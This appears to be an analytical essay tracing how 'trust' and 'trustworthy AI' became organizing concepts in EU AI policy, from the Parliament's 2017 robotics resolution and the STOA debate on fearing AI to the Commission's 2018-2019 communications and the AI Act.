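# How trust became the organizing concept of European AI policy

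## Trust, trustworthiness and the European institutions

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 1*, the law is meant to improve the EU's internal market, encourage "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights to a high standard, and support innovation. Uptake means use by businesses, public bodies and citizens, and "human-centric" is the EU's term for AI that serves people and respects their rights. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, but in Article 1 they changed only a point about support for smaller companies and kept the wording on "human-centric and trustworthy" AI.

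The phrase joins uptake, which is something people do, with trustworthiness, which is a quality that an AI system or the organisation behind it may have. A policymaker who expects trustworthiness to lead to uptake has to assume that people will come to trust the systems that deserve it and that they will use the systems they trust, and either assumption can be wrong.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the modern philosophy of trust goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*. Baier imagines a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to shop will keep buying there. They may count on new security guards to deter poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for profit, but they no longer trust the shop. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier writes. On this account, to trust someone is to rely on their good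 will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they had never depended on his caring about them. Baier therefore first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

Trust in this sense also leaves the other person some discretion. A parent who trusts a babysitter with a child lets the babysitter decide, within limits, how to look after the child. Repainting the nursery would exceed those limits, even if the babysitter meant well. Because trust involves this discretion, it conflicts with close supervision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* says that, beyond some threshold, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust that person.

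This is awkward for a law meant to create trust through checks. In her BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people who have guarantees or proofs do not need to trust. When tests and certificates work, they give people grounds to rely on a product without considering anyone's good will. But O'Neill also holds that guarantees are never complete. After auditors check the accounts, someone still has to decide whether to trust the auditors. On that view, inspection moves the need for trust from the maker to the inspector.

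Reliance is a simpler notion than trust. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) adopt the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, on which to rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. Drivers rely on seat belts without needing to be certain that the belts will hold, and without attributing kindness to them.

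According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics of Baier's account object that people trust strangers without presuming good will in them, and that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Other theorists leave out motives and treat trust as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low, but they can then hardly distinguish trust from reliance. The choice between these accounts matters for AI because software has no good will, and some philosophers conclude that a machine cannot be trustworthy.

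Despite this disagreement, the main terms can be defined well enough to use. Trust is the attitude of a person or a public who accept being vulnerable to someone or something because they expect to be treated well. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, without assuming that it has good will. Trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust. Zanotti and colleagues note a difference in grammar, since trust needs someone who trusts, while a person can be trustworthy even if nobody trusts them. For O'Neill, judging trustworthiness means judging honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand, so a good doctor may still be a poor judge of investments.

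### When trust and trustworthiness come apart

Trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property, so either can exist without the other. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, stresses that people both doubt trustworthy systems and trust untrustworthy ones. The examples for the four combinations below are adapted from *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, an article on medical ethics.

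| | The system deserves trust | The system does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | *Justified trust.* A patient accepts a drug recommendation from a tool because it has a good record and has passed proper trials. | *Misplaced trust.* A patient follows a dangerous tool because its developers advertise it aggressively. |
| **People distrust it** | *Unjustified distrust.* A patient refuses a well-tested tool out of antisemitism, because the head of the company is Jewish. | *Justified distrust.* A patient from an ethnic minority doubts a diagnosis because the developers trained the tool only on data from other populations. |

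The article on medical AI also divides each cell by whether the person's reasons are good, which makes eight cases. Only two are sound: trusting a trustworthy system for good reasons, and distrusting an untrustworthy one for good reasons. Someone who trusts an excellent tool merely because it is convenient will do well this time, but the same habit will lead them to trust the next convenient tool, which may be a bad one.

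Examining an AI system does not always show whether people should trust it. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* that good design should not by itself persuade the people a system affects to trust it, if there is good reason to believe that somebody is using it against their interests. If an employer buys very accurate software to find out which employees are thinking of joining a union, those employees have good reason to distrust it, and its accuracy makes things worse for them.

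The term "trustworthy AI" conflates at least five meanings, according to *Artificial intelligence by any other name* (Stix, 2022), a history of the term. They include technology that is worthy of its users' trust and technology that users merely see as trustworthy. A policy can therefore persuade users to trust a technology without making it worthy of their trust. O'Neill often warns of this danger with the example of the fraudster Bernard Madoff, whose clients handed over billions of dollars. In the briefing note *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), O'Neill observes that nobody would think more trust could have helped Madoff's clients, and calls it foolish to aim simply for more trust in institutions. The sensible aim is well-placed trust together with well-placed mistrust.

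In a hypothetical example, a company uses a screening tool to sort 1,000 job applications into suitable and unsuitable. The tool is right in 80% of cases, so it gets 200 wrong. The recruiters accept 98% of the results and read the 20 applications they doubt themselves, always judging them correctly. If their doubts are random, they correct about 4 errors and miss 196. Even if all 20 results they doubt are wrong, they miss 180.

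If the company now runs a campaign to raise the recruiters' trust in the tool and changes nothing else, acceptance might rise from 98% to 100%, and all 200 mistakes would go through. The campaign would look like a success in a survey of the recruiters. It would save the company from reading 20 files, but it would also lead to between 4 and 20 more wrong decisions about people's jobs.

Two other measures would have helped. The company could improve the tool. At 95% accuracy, about 49 mistakes would go through if the recruiters still accepted 98% of verdicts and chose at random which to doubt. Or the company could teach the recruiters where the tool tends to go wrong. If they then reread 300 files, including 150 of the 200 with mistaken verdicts, only 50 mistakes would remain. Acceptance would drop to 70%, but the results would be far better than when the recruiters accepted 98% of the same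 tool's verdicts.

The calculation assumes that a recruiter's second look is more accurate than the tool's first. If recruiters doubted verdicts at random and judged fewer than 80% of the doubted files correctly, they would do better to leave the verdicts alone, and more reliance on the tool would be an improvement. This is the respectable case for promoting uptake, and it applies when people turn down something better than their own judgement. Whether it applies in a given situation depends on how good the tool and the people are, which can't be settled by asking people how much they trust AI. O'Neill's "Linking Trust to Trustworthiness" similarly argues that opinion polls on general attitudes are useful to those who want to influence the public, but of little use to anyone trying to place trust well.

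What people say about AI also differs from what they do with it. Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI advice on moral questions less than human advice, but changed their judgements about equally in response to either. Their review concludes that engineers may be able to build a safe system but cannot program trust into it. Even explaining how a system reaches its results has had mixed effects on trust. So a law could make AI more trustworthy without increasing people's trust in it, and even if their trust did increase, they might not use AI more.

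### Who does what in the European Union

The European Commission is the EU's executive. It drafts policy and, with few exceptions, is the only institution that can propose laws. Its proposals go to the European Parliament, which citizens elect every five years, and the Council of the European Union (the Council), which consists of ministers from the national governments. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, defined in Article 289 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament and the Council adopt laws jointly, so either can block a proposal.

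The AI Act took more than three years by this route. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, a database of EU documents, the Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, and the two reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The amending regulation of 2026 took less than eight months from proposal to signature. Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council made its decision on 29 June, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026).

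The European Parliamentary Research Service writes briefings and longer studies for members of Parliament. The Panel for the Future of Science and Technology is a group of members who commission studies on new technologies. It is known as STOA, after its older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. The Commission can also seek outside advice, and in June 2018 it appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a body of 52 people from various sectors (EARTO, *EC presented next steps for AI ethics guidelines*, 2019).

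The documents these bodies produce can look alike and use the same vocabulary, but their legal force differs enormously:

- A *briefing* from the research service informs members of Parliament. It binds nobody and does not even represent Parliament's official position.
- A *resolution* does represent it, because the full Parliament votes on it. It carries political weight and creates no legal duties for companies or citizens. Parliament can use one to ask the Commission for a law, and a Commission that declines must give its reasons.
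- A *communication* is a statement of policy by the Commission. In the one on building trust in AI, of April 2019, which survives in the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), the Commission described the expert group's work on ethics guidelines, including a first draft from December 2018. Nobody had to do anything differently as a result.
- A *white paper* comes earlier in the process than a bill. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, describes it as a set of proposals for action with which the Commission means to launch a debate and arrive at a political consensus.
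- A *regulation* is law. Article 288 of the treaty, in the European Union's 2012 text, makes it binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all member states. A company in Lisbon has to obey it without the Portuguese parliament passing anything.

The expert group's guidelines are non-binding advice. Most regulators around the world went no further than non-binding documents on AI, as Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, but the EU went on to adopt binding rules.

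### Timeline

| Date | Document or decision |
|---|---|
| May 2016 | Draft report on civil law rules for robotics, from Parliament's legal affairs committee |
| February 2017 | Parliament's resolution on civil law rules for robotics |
| April 2018 | The Commission's AI strategy, a communication titled *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* |
| December 2018 | Coordinated Plan on AI, by the Commission with the member states; first draft of the expert group's guidelines |
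| February 2019 | Parliament's resolution on industrial policy for AI and robotics |
| April 2019 | The expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*; the Commission's communication on building trust |
| June 2019 | The expert group's policy and investment recommendations |
| February 2020 | The Commission's White Paper on AI |
| October 2020 | Parliament's resolution on an ethical framework for AI |
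| April 2021 | The Commission's proposal for the AI Act |
| December 2022 | The Council's negotiating position on the Act |
| June 2023 | Parliament's negotiating position on the Act |
| December 2023 | Deal between Parliament and the Council |
| June 2024 | Signature of the AI Act; publication in July, entry into force on 1 August |
| July 2025 | Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary document |
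| November 2025 | The Commission's proposal to amend the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| July 2026 | Adoption and publication of the amending regulation |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | New starting dates for the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, in two groups |

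## The European Parliament's first reports on AI, 2016 to 2019

In the European Parliament's first reports on AI, members mostly asked who should pay when a robot causes harm. The legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015. The Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux was its rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through Parliament. She presented a draft resolution, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), on 31 May 2016. The full Parliament adopted a much-revised version, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February 2017. It passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

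In both versions Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive, a type of EU law that sets aims for member states to write into their national law. On several subjects members changed what they asked for, or how they described the problem:

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for damage | Strict liability, as a rule | The Commission should evaluate strict liability and a "risk management approach" before choosing |
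| Legal status of robots | "Electronic persons" with rights and obligations, as one option to study | The same option, "in the long run", with no mention of rights |
| European agency for robotics and AI | Parliament calls for its creation | Parliament asks the Commission to consider it |
| Jobs and welfare | Serious consideration of a general basic income; companies must disclose how many robots they use | Neither; the Commission should study what might happen to social security |
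| Long-term benefits | "Virtually unbounded prosperity" | Removed |
| AI beyond human intellect | Possible within a few decades, with a possible threat to human control and survival | Possible in the long term, with no threat mentioned |

### Liability and ethics

Delvaux started from a gap in the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which let injured people claim against a manufacturer without showing negligence but required them to prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between the two. If a care robot left the factory in good order, learned from months of work in a nursing home and then dropped a patient, the patient might find no manufacturing defect to point to. Under the strict liability Delvaux proposed, the patient would have to prove only the injury and that the robot's behaviour caused it.

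By 2017 Parliament was less sure, and it asked the Commission to evaluate an alternative called the risk management approach. This approach puts liability on whoever was able to minimise the risk and deal with the consequences, rather than on the person who acted negligently. Under either approach, members wanted compulsory insurance, as for cars, and suggested a fund to pay for damage that no insurance covers.

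Members also reversed a rule for dividing responsibility. Under Parliament's draft, the more a robot could learn and act for itself, the less responsibility other parties would bear, although a long "education" would add to the responsibility of its "teacher". That rule would have favoured the makers of the least predictable machines. In the final text, more autonomy means more responsibility for the trainer, and "at least at the present stage" a human has to be responsible. That requirement fits badly with the idea of electronic persons, which would let a robot owe damages, as a company can. Parliament kept that idea only as the last of six options for the Commission to explore.

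Parliament put the law first and treated ethics as a complement to it. It attached a Charter on Robotics, drawn up with help from the staff of STOA, its science and technology panel. The charter includes a voluntary code for engineers with four principles: beneficence (robots should act in people's best interests), non-maleficence (they should not harm people), autonomy (people should decide freely how they deal with robots) and justice (the benefits should be distributed fairly). It also includes a code for research ethics committees and model "licences" for designers and users. Under their licence, designers should fit kill switches, make robots recognisable as robots, and get a research ethics committee's approval before testing one in a real environment. The drafters added that the code should not replace the need to deal with the major legal problems.

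### The word "trust" in 2017

The word "trust" occurs three times in the resolution and its annex, always as part of an adjective. Two uses are in a paragraph about people who depend on implants and other vital medical devices. The European Parliament recommended creating "independent trusted entities" to maintain and repair these devices, especially after the original supplier stopped doing so. Manufacturers would have to give these entities the design instructions and source code, much as publishers deposit books in a national library. The third use is in the licence for designers, under which they should use "trustworthy system design principles", partly for security. The 2016 draft contained only the third use.

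The paragraph on implants comes close to describing trust in Annette Baier's sense, because patients are vulnerable to whoever controls the software inside them. But Parliament never discussed whether the public trusts AI, or presented trust as something people need before they will use AI.

Members did consider public acceptance. They expected the charter to "address public concerns" and noted that care robots were winning broader acceptance among consumers. In an opinion printed with the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the transport committee observed that driverless metros had long since proved reliable and gained a high level of public acceptance. This is reliance rather than trust, because passengers can judge the metros by their record and, with compulsory insurance, would know that someone will pay if something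 goes wrong.

### How the warning about human survival disappeared

The largest substantive change on catastrophic risk was in one recital, a statement of reasons at the start of the text. Delvaux wrote in recital I of the draft that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. If humanity did not prepare, she wrote, this could challenge humanity's capacity to control its own creation and, perhaps, "to ensure the survival of the species". In recital P of the adopted resolution, Parliament noted only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

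Committee members had tabled their amendments in October 2016. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), which collects the first 132, contains five on this recital:

- Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, all liberals, proposed deleting it.
- Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, proposed keeping the claim about surpassing human intellect and cutting everything about control and survival.
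- Delvaux proposed keeping the whole warning but replacing "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective".
- Angel Dzhambazki of Bulgaria proposed keeping it with "closely monitored" in place of "prepared for", and placing the danger "at some future point".
- Notis Marias of Greece proposed keeping it and adding that AI might surpass human capacity "to some degree".

Voss's cut combined with Delvaux's new date gives almost exactly the sentence that Parliament adopted, so the sentence was most likely a compromise between the two, though no document in the file confirms this. The full Parliament did not make the cut, because the shorter version was already in the text that the legal affairs committee approved on 12 January 2017, by 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions.

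It is harder to establish why the committee made the change. None of the five amendments comes with a written justification. Six other committees sent opinions on the draft, but none asked for the change, and some leaned the other way. The civil liberties committee wanted AI with built-in autonomy to be subject to certain principles, for example that a robot must obey a human and remain under human control. The environment committee called for assessments of the long-term moral and ethical implications of new technologies.

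Other amendments by Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg suggest that they wanted a text about AI as people were already using it. They tried to delete the opening recital, about Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, and to replace a passage about humankind on the threshold of a new era with one about the falling cost of goods and services. They also proposed a recital that praised the economic benefits of machine learning and raised problems of discrimination, due process and transparency, and Parliament adopted it word for word. Delvaux proposed deleting the promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity", and it was removed.

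The committee may have been removing speculation, both hopeful and fearful, but that explains only some of the changes. Parliament dropped the warning about survival but kept the reference to Frankenstein and the claim that AI might surpass human intellect. The disagreement was also not simply between supporters and opponents of regulation. Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2015/2103(INL)*, a record of that member's amendments, shows that Dzhambazki tried to delete both the European agency and the basic income but kept the warning.

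The revision also added precautions that would make more sense if the warning had stayed. Parliament now considered it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times", which the draft had not demanded. It called for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities", where the draft had asked for research programmes with a mechanism for checking results in the short term. It also adopted a call from the employment committee's opinion for a structured public dialogue, as soon as possible, on the consequences of developing these technologies.

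These additions had little effect on the legislation that Parliament requested. Parliament kept the draft's request for a law on questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, but removed a request that the Commission update the law if robots became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict. It left long-term risk to research and public discussion and requested no legal action on it.

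Parliament cut its plainest statement of catastrophic risk when trust played almost no part in its thinking about AI, so the trust framing did not cause the cut. This matters for the later argument over whether talk of trust pushed that risk aside, although the framing could still have had that effect afterwards.

### Should we fear artificial intelligence?

Eight months later, on 19 October 2017, STOA held an event in Brussels on whether optimism about AI is rational, at the request of María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal member. In the opening lecture, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argued from long-run measures of human well-being that life is getting better and will probably continue to. Four speakers from different disciplines then turned to AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service published their essays in March 2018 as *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*

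In the foreword to the collection, Giménez Barbat warned politicians against legislating on problems that do not exist, and attributed the fear of a hostile superintelligence to an ancestral tendency towards pessimism. Pinker, in an endorsement that Philip Boucher of STOA's foresight unit printed in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* (2018), called many of the hopes and fears "barely grounded in reality". Views in the essays themselves varied much more than these two comments suggest.

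Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, was the most dismissive of the danger. His essay in the collection's Spanish edition, *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), divides AI into the reality of specialised tools, such as speech recognition and fraud detection, and the fiction of a superintelligence that kills everyone. Bentley supports this with "laws" of AI. One is that intelligence grows only in response to difficulty, so a system that reads number plates for the police will never become cleverer by modifying itself, because its work demands nothing more. Another is that intelligence requires the right structure, so adding simulated neurons or computers does not by itself produce a mind. Bentley also argues that even a superintelligence would have no reason to harm people, because people will shape AI to their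 needs as they have shaped crops, livestock and pets.

The first law is a reasonable argument against an AI becoming superintelligent by accident, but a weaker one against people building such an AI on purpose. Bentley accepts that developers could cultivate a general intelligence by giving a system harder and more varied problems and keeping the algorithms that succeed. He also mentions that hundreds of companies and thousands of researchers were working on AI. If intelligence grows under pressure, those companies were well placed to apply that pressure. The comparison with pets has a similar gap. Breeders shaped dogs because they controlled which dogs bred, but the dispute was about whether people would keep that sort of control over a more intelligent system.

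Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, took a middle position. In the essay *Scaling Up Humanity*, Brundage notes that experts' expectations run from certain benefit to possible human extinction, and argues for "conditional optimism", the view that AI has countless malicious uses but could help people solve complex problems under the right conditions. At the workshop, Brundage concluded that people should think carefully about how to shape AI's development to increase the benefits and limit the harm. A reader who doubts that governments and companies will bring about the right conditions could accept this argument and still be a pessimist, because it is more a conditional claim than a forecast.

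The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström argued for taking extreme risks seriously. As Boucher and Lawrie (2017) summarise his argument in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*, a report on the workshop, the chance of very bad outcomes may be small and is poorly understood, but the outcomes are grave enough to demand attention. To take a hypothetical example, if an event that would kill 8 billion people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the expected loss would be 8 million lives. A government would not ignore a danger of that size merely because it was unlikely.

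The obvious objection is that nobody knows whether the figure is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Häggström answered in part that people entering unknown territory may be making fundamental mistakes. Such ignorance is a poor basis for ruling out a disaster. He and Bentley therefore disagreed mainly about how confident anyone could be that the dangerous kind of AI was impossible.

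Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, rejected the choice between optimism and pessimism and called for rational risk management. He worried, among other things, that strict rules in one place could drive controversial research, such as attempts to create artificial consciousness, to countries with fewer ethical concerns. A European code alone could make matters worse, so he argued for international cooperation and a global code of ethics. His related list, "Fifteen Recommendations", came out the same year in Stiftung Mercator's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Metzinger and Häggström both reappear in the account of the expert group's guidelines.

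Trust was a minor theme. In the foreword, Giménez Barbat wrote that the event's purpose was to ask whether people could trust AI to benefit society. But STOA asked the four authors a question about fear, which it also printed on the cover. To answer it, they had to say how bad AI might become, and Häggström and Metzinger could do so directly. They would have had less opportunity to do this if STOA had asked how to win people's trust.

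### From fear to trust: the briefings of 2019

Boucher's introduction to the essays said that any single rational position on AI's future would be more nuanced than unbridled optimism or crippling fear. A year later, Boucher (2019) made a firmer distinction in *Why artificial intelligence matters*, a briefing for members of Parliament that sorts the challenges of AI into "current" and "speculative" ones. The briefing points out that the term AI covers both tools for the early diagnosis of cancer, which Boucher calls a fact, and self-replicating robots, which might have extreme implications centuries from now but which Boucher calls "a speculated and unlikely future".

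Boucher is right that arguments about AI should specify which methods, contexts, timeframes and probabilities they concern, because a member of Parliament deciding on rules for cancer screening gains nothing from a debate about robot armies. Boucher also grants that all kinds of AI are worth discussing. But the list leaves out severity, which was Häggström's main point. How much attention a danger should get depends on how severe it would be as well as how likely it is.

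The example also makes the sorting look easier than it is, because self-replicating robots centuries away are plainly speculative. Delvaux's draft was about AI that might surpass human intellect within a few decades. Such a system fits neither category well, since it does not exist yet but its developers may be working towards it. A division between what exists and what does not also goes out of date as the technology improves. Boucher nevertheless kept the division in a longer study for STOA, *Artificial intelligence* (2020), which covers "current and speculative techniques".

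In the 2019 briefing, Boucher warns that society can miss out on benefits by underusing AI, and that people can also overuse it by applying it where it does not belong. Warning about both was an improvement on simply wanting more uptake, because it allows that in some settings the right amount of AI is less than the present amount, or none.

Boucher argues that the promoters of AI have to earn trust, and that they do so by admitting its drawbacks. This is close to Onora O'Neill's aim of well-placed trust. It can conflict with the aim of increasing uptake, because admitting drawbacks will sometimes persuade people not to use a system, which is the correct result when the drawbacks are serious. Boucher's account of trust therefore supports wider use only where AI is good enough that people will still choose it once they know its drawbacks.

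By September 2019 the expert group had published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and Parliament's researchers were using the new terms. That month Tambiama Madiega of the research service published a briefing, *EU guidelines on ethics in artificial intelligence*, which presents the EU's "human-centric" approach as a response to Parliament's 2017 call to complement the law with guiding ethical principles. The briefing discusses the guidelines and the difficulties of applying them, then sets out what the EU could do next, from further guidance to technical standards to legislation. The proposals it reports include common rules on transparency, compulsory assessments of the effects on fundamental rights, and a legal framework for face recognition. Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be president of the Commission, had already promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of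 AI.

Madiega's account of how the policy developed is accurate but selective. In 2017 Parliament asked first for a law on liability, with ethical principles to complement it. By 2019 the principles had become the starting point, and the open question was how much of them to turn into law.

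## The Commission's 2018 strategy: trust as a condition for using AI

Between April 2018 and April 2019 the Commission made trust part of its economic policy on AI through three non-binding communications: a strategy, a plan prepared with the member states, and a response to the expert group's guidelines. In the strategy, trust was one of several reasons for having good digital laws. A year later the Commission was calling trust a prerequisite for the European approach and a selling point for European companies.

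### The strategy of April 2018

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, published on 25 April 2018, aims to boost the EU's technological capacity and the uptake of AI, prepare people for changes in work, and ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". The Commission estimated that companies and public bodies in the EU had put EUR 4 to 5 billion into AI research and development in 2017. It wanted at least EUR 20 billion over the three years to the end of 2020, and then more than EUR 20 billion every year for a decade. Its own contribution up to 2020 was about EUR 1.5 billion. It also cited figures from the consultancy McKinsey that put private investment in 2016 at EUR 2.4 to 3.2 billion in Europe, EUR 6.5 to 9.7 billion in Asia and EUR 12.1 to 18.6 billion in North America.

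The word "trust" appears seven times in the strategy, once in the introduction and six times in the part on ethics and law, but never in the pages on investment and uptake. "Trustworthy" does not appear, and "human-centric" appears only once, in a passage about retraining workers. In a communication of April 2021, the European Commission described the policy it had launched in 2018 as one of "ensuring that AI is human-centric and trustworthy", although it had mostly adopted those terms after publishing the strategy.

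The strategy linked nearly every mention of trust to a particular law or technical measure. It called the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was about to take effect, "a major step for building trust". It said two pending proposals, on the privacy of electronic communications and on cybersecurity, would strengthen trust online. It also said people needed to understand how AI works, so the EU should support research into explaining its results. Safety standards would increase consumer trust, and a reliable way to claim compensation would build "user trust and social acceptance".

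The Commission therefore expected trust to come from laws that the EU had already passed or that the Commission had already proposed, mostly for other reasons. The *Policy Brief* from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, described the strategy as "concrete funding for research projects, clear social goals and more thinking about everything else", and noted that the Commission had announced no new legislative proposal.

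When the European Commission discussed why companies were slow to take up digital technology, it reported that 25% of large companies and 10% of small and medium-sized ones used big data analytics in 2017, and that a third of the workforce lacked basic digital skills. It didn't mention distrust. Its remedies addressed the low uptake and the lack of skills. For instance, a small maker of metal car parts could ask one of more than 400 Digital Innovation Hubs for help, and experts would visit the factory and propose a way to use AI, partly at the EU's expense. This manufacturer's problem is that it doesn't know what to do with AI, and trusting AI more would not solve that.

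### From "trusted" to "trustworthy"

In December 2018, the European Commission first called trust a condition for using AI. In *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the communication that introduced the plan, it described trust as "necessary for societies to accept and use AI". To gain trust, the technology should be predictable, responsible and verifiable, respect fundamental rights and follow ethical rules. Otherwise, the Commission warned, AI might shut people in echo chambers or reinforce discrimination, as when a chatbot became racist within 24 hours.

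These are good reasons to improve AI, but they do not show that people will stop using bad AI. Echo chambers suggest the opposite, because people get into them by using a service heavily.

The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published as an annex, contains the phrase "trusted AI" three times and "trustworthy" once. The expert group replaced "trusted" with "trustworthy" while writing its guidelines. According to *Culture by design* (Hasselbalch, 2020), an account by a member of the group, the working title was "Trusted AI" until the members concluded that it was not enough for people to trust AI and that the EU had to ensure developers built trustworthiness into it.

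In the annex, the European Commission said that citizens needed a clear legal framework in order to trust AI, and that companies needed one for "investment security". A company deciding whether to buy an AI system wants to know what the law requires and who pays if something goes wrong. Clear rules can settle both questions without changing how anyone feels about AI.

Two other items in the annex could raise uptake without making AI more trustworthy. The Commission and the member states would prepare material for awareness campaigns "on the benefits of AI", with no mention of its drawbacks. The use of certain AI products "may be made compulsory" in security-relevant businesses, such as banks and producers of radioactive materials.

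On 8 April 2019 the Commission endorsed the expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it called trust "a prerequisite" for a human-centric approach and attributed this view to its 2018 strategy and the plan, although the strategy had made a much weaker claim. It warned that applying AI carelessly would cause "reluctance by citizens to accept or use it", and wanted AI that was "worthy of the public's trust".

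The commercial argument also became much more prominent. The argument was that ethical AI would be "a win-win proposition", making the public more accepting and giving European companies a brand, even "a distinctive trademark". Andrus Ansip, the Commission's vice-president for the digital single market, put the condition most strongly in a statement printed by Digitalisation World: "It is only with trust that our society can fully benefit from technologies."

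### The argument from rules to use

The Commission never set out its reasoning in full, but the three communications together imply an argument with four steps:

1. Rules and guidelines make AI trustworthy.
2. People see that it is trustworthy.
3. They therefore trust it.
4. Because they trust it, they use it more.

The Commission argued at length only for the claim that rules make AI trustworthy. It named measures and explained their purpose. For example, a developer who records where the training data came from and tests the system for bias is more likely to find a bias before the system harms anyone. But in 2019 these rules were only voluntary guidelines and older, general laws that also applied to AI. The Commission was still studying whether the laws on safety and liability had gaps.

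The 2018 strategy said less about how people would recognise trustworthy AI. It called for consumers to receive clear information about AI products and to know when they were dealing with a machine. In 2019, the European Commission wrote that audits and the availability of audit reports strongly contribute to "the trustworthiness of the technology". This mixes up two effects. The prospect of an audit may make a developer more careful, which makes the system more trustworthy. Publishing the report helps other people decide whether to trust the system, and if the report is bad, they should trust it less.

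A brand could reach customers who would never read an audit report, but it is informative only if someone keeps bad products from using it. Apart from a cybersecurity certification scheme, the Commission proposed no label or certificate that would let customers distinguish trustworthy systems from those merely advertised as trustworthy.

The Commission assumed that people who saw good evidence would respond with trust. It asserted that people would use AI only if they trusted it, but it cited no survey or study to support this in any of the three communications. In the strategy, it complained that many debates about AI rested on "opinions, hearsay and assumptions" and promised to monitor uptake.

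Everett and colleagues' review of the psychological research shows that trust does not guarantee use. Trust may not be necessary for use either, since people can rely on a spam filter without trusting it. The strategy opens with examples of AI that people already used every day to translate, make subtitles and block spam, before the expert group had written anything.

The argument also applies only to people who avoid AI because they distrust it. Suppose 100 small companies do not use AI, 20 because they distrust it and 80 because they lack the skills, the data or a use for it. If half of the 20 hear about the new rules, and half of those come to trust AI as a result, 5 companies change their minds. Training and technical support might do more, because they could help some of the other 80.

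People affected by AI do not always choose to use it. The Commission wanted public administrations to be "frontrunners" in AI. If a benefits office buys a system that sorts claims, uptake rises whether or not claimants trust it, unless they protest, sue or vote the government out. Claimants have the most to lose from an untrustworthy system, but uptake figures would reflect only the office's decision.

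This argument also has no clear place for dangers that do not put users off. In the strategy, the European Commission wrote that AI "is not science fiction" and listed risks involving safety, liability, security, bias and discrimination. In the Coordinated Plan, it added autonomous weapons and insisted on human control over the use of lethal force. None of the three communications mentions that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity, a possibility Parliament had noted in February 2017. If such a system were useful and pleasant to deal with, people might adopt it eagerly even if they risked losing control over it.

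### Where the vocabulary came from

The Commission took the economic argument about trust from earlier EU law on the digital economy. In 2014 the EU adopted a regulation on "trust services", which vouch for electronic signatures, seals and time stamps. Legislators justified it partly by arguing that people who lack trust hesitate to do business online. In the recitals of the 2016 GDPR, they likewise presented strong, well-enforced data protection as a way to create the trust that the digital economy needs to grow.

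By 2018 the Commission was using this argument routinely. Krarup and Horst (2023), in *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making*, quote "Completing a trusted Digital Single Market for all", a paper the Commission wrote that year for a meeting of EU leaders. The Commission argued that strong data protection would dispel people's doubts about the misuse of their data and create trust, and that without that trust "the potential of a thriving data economy will not be met". In the Coordinated Plan, it made almost the same claim about AI and called the GDPR "the anchor of trust in the single market for data".

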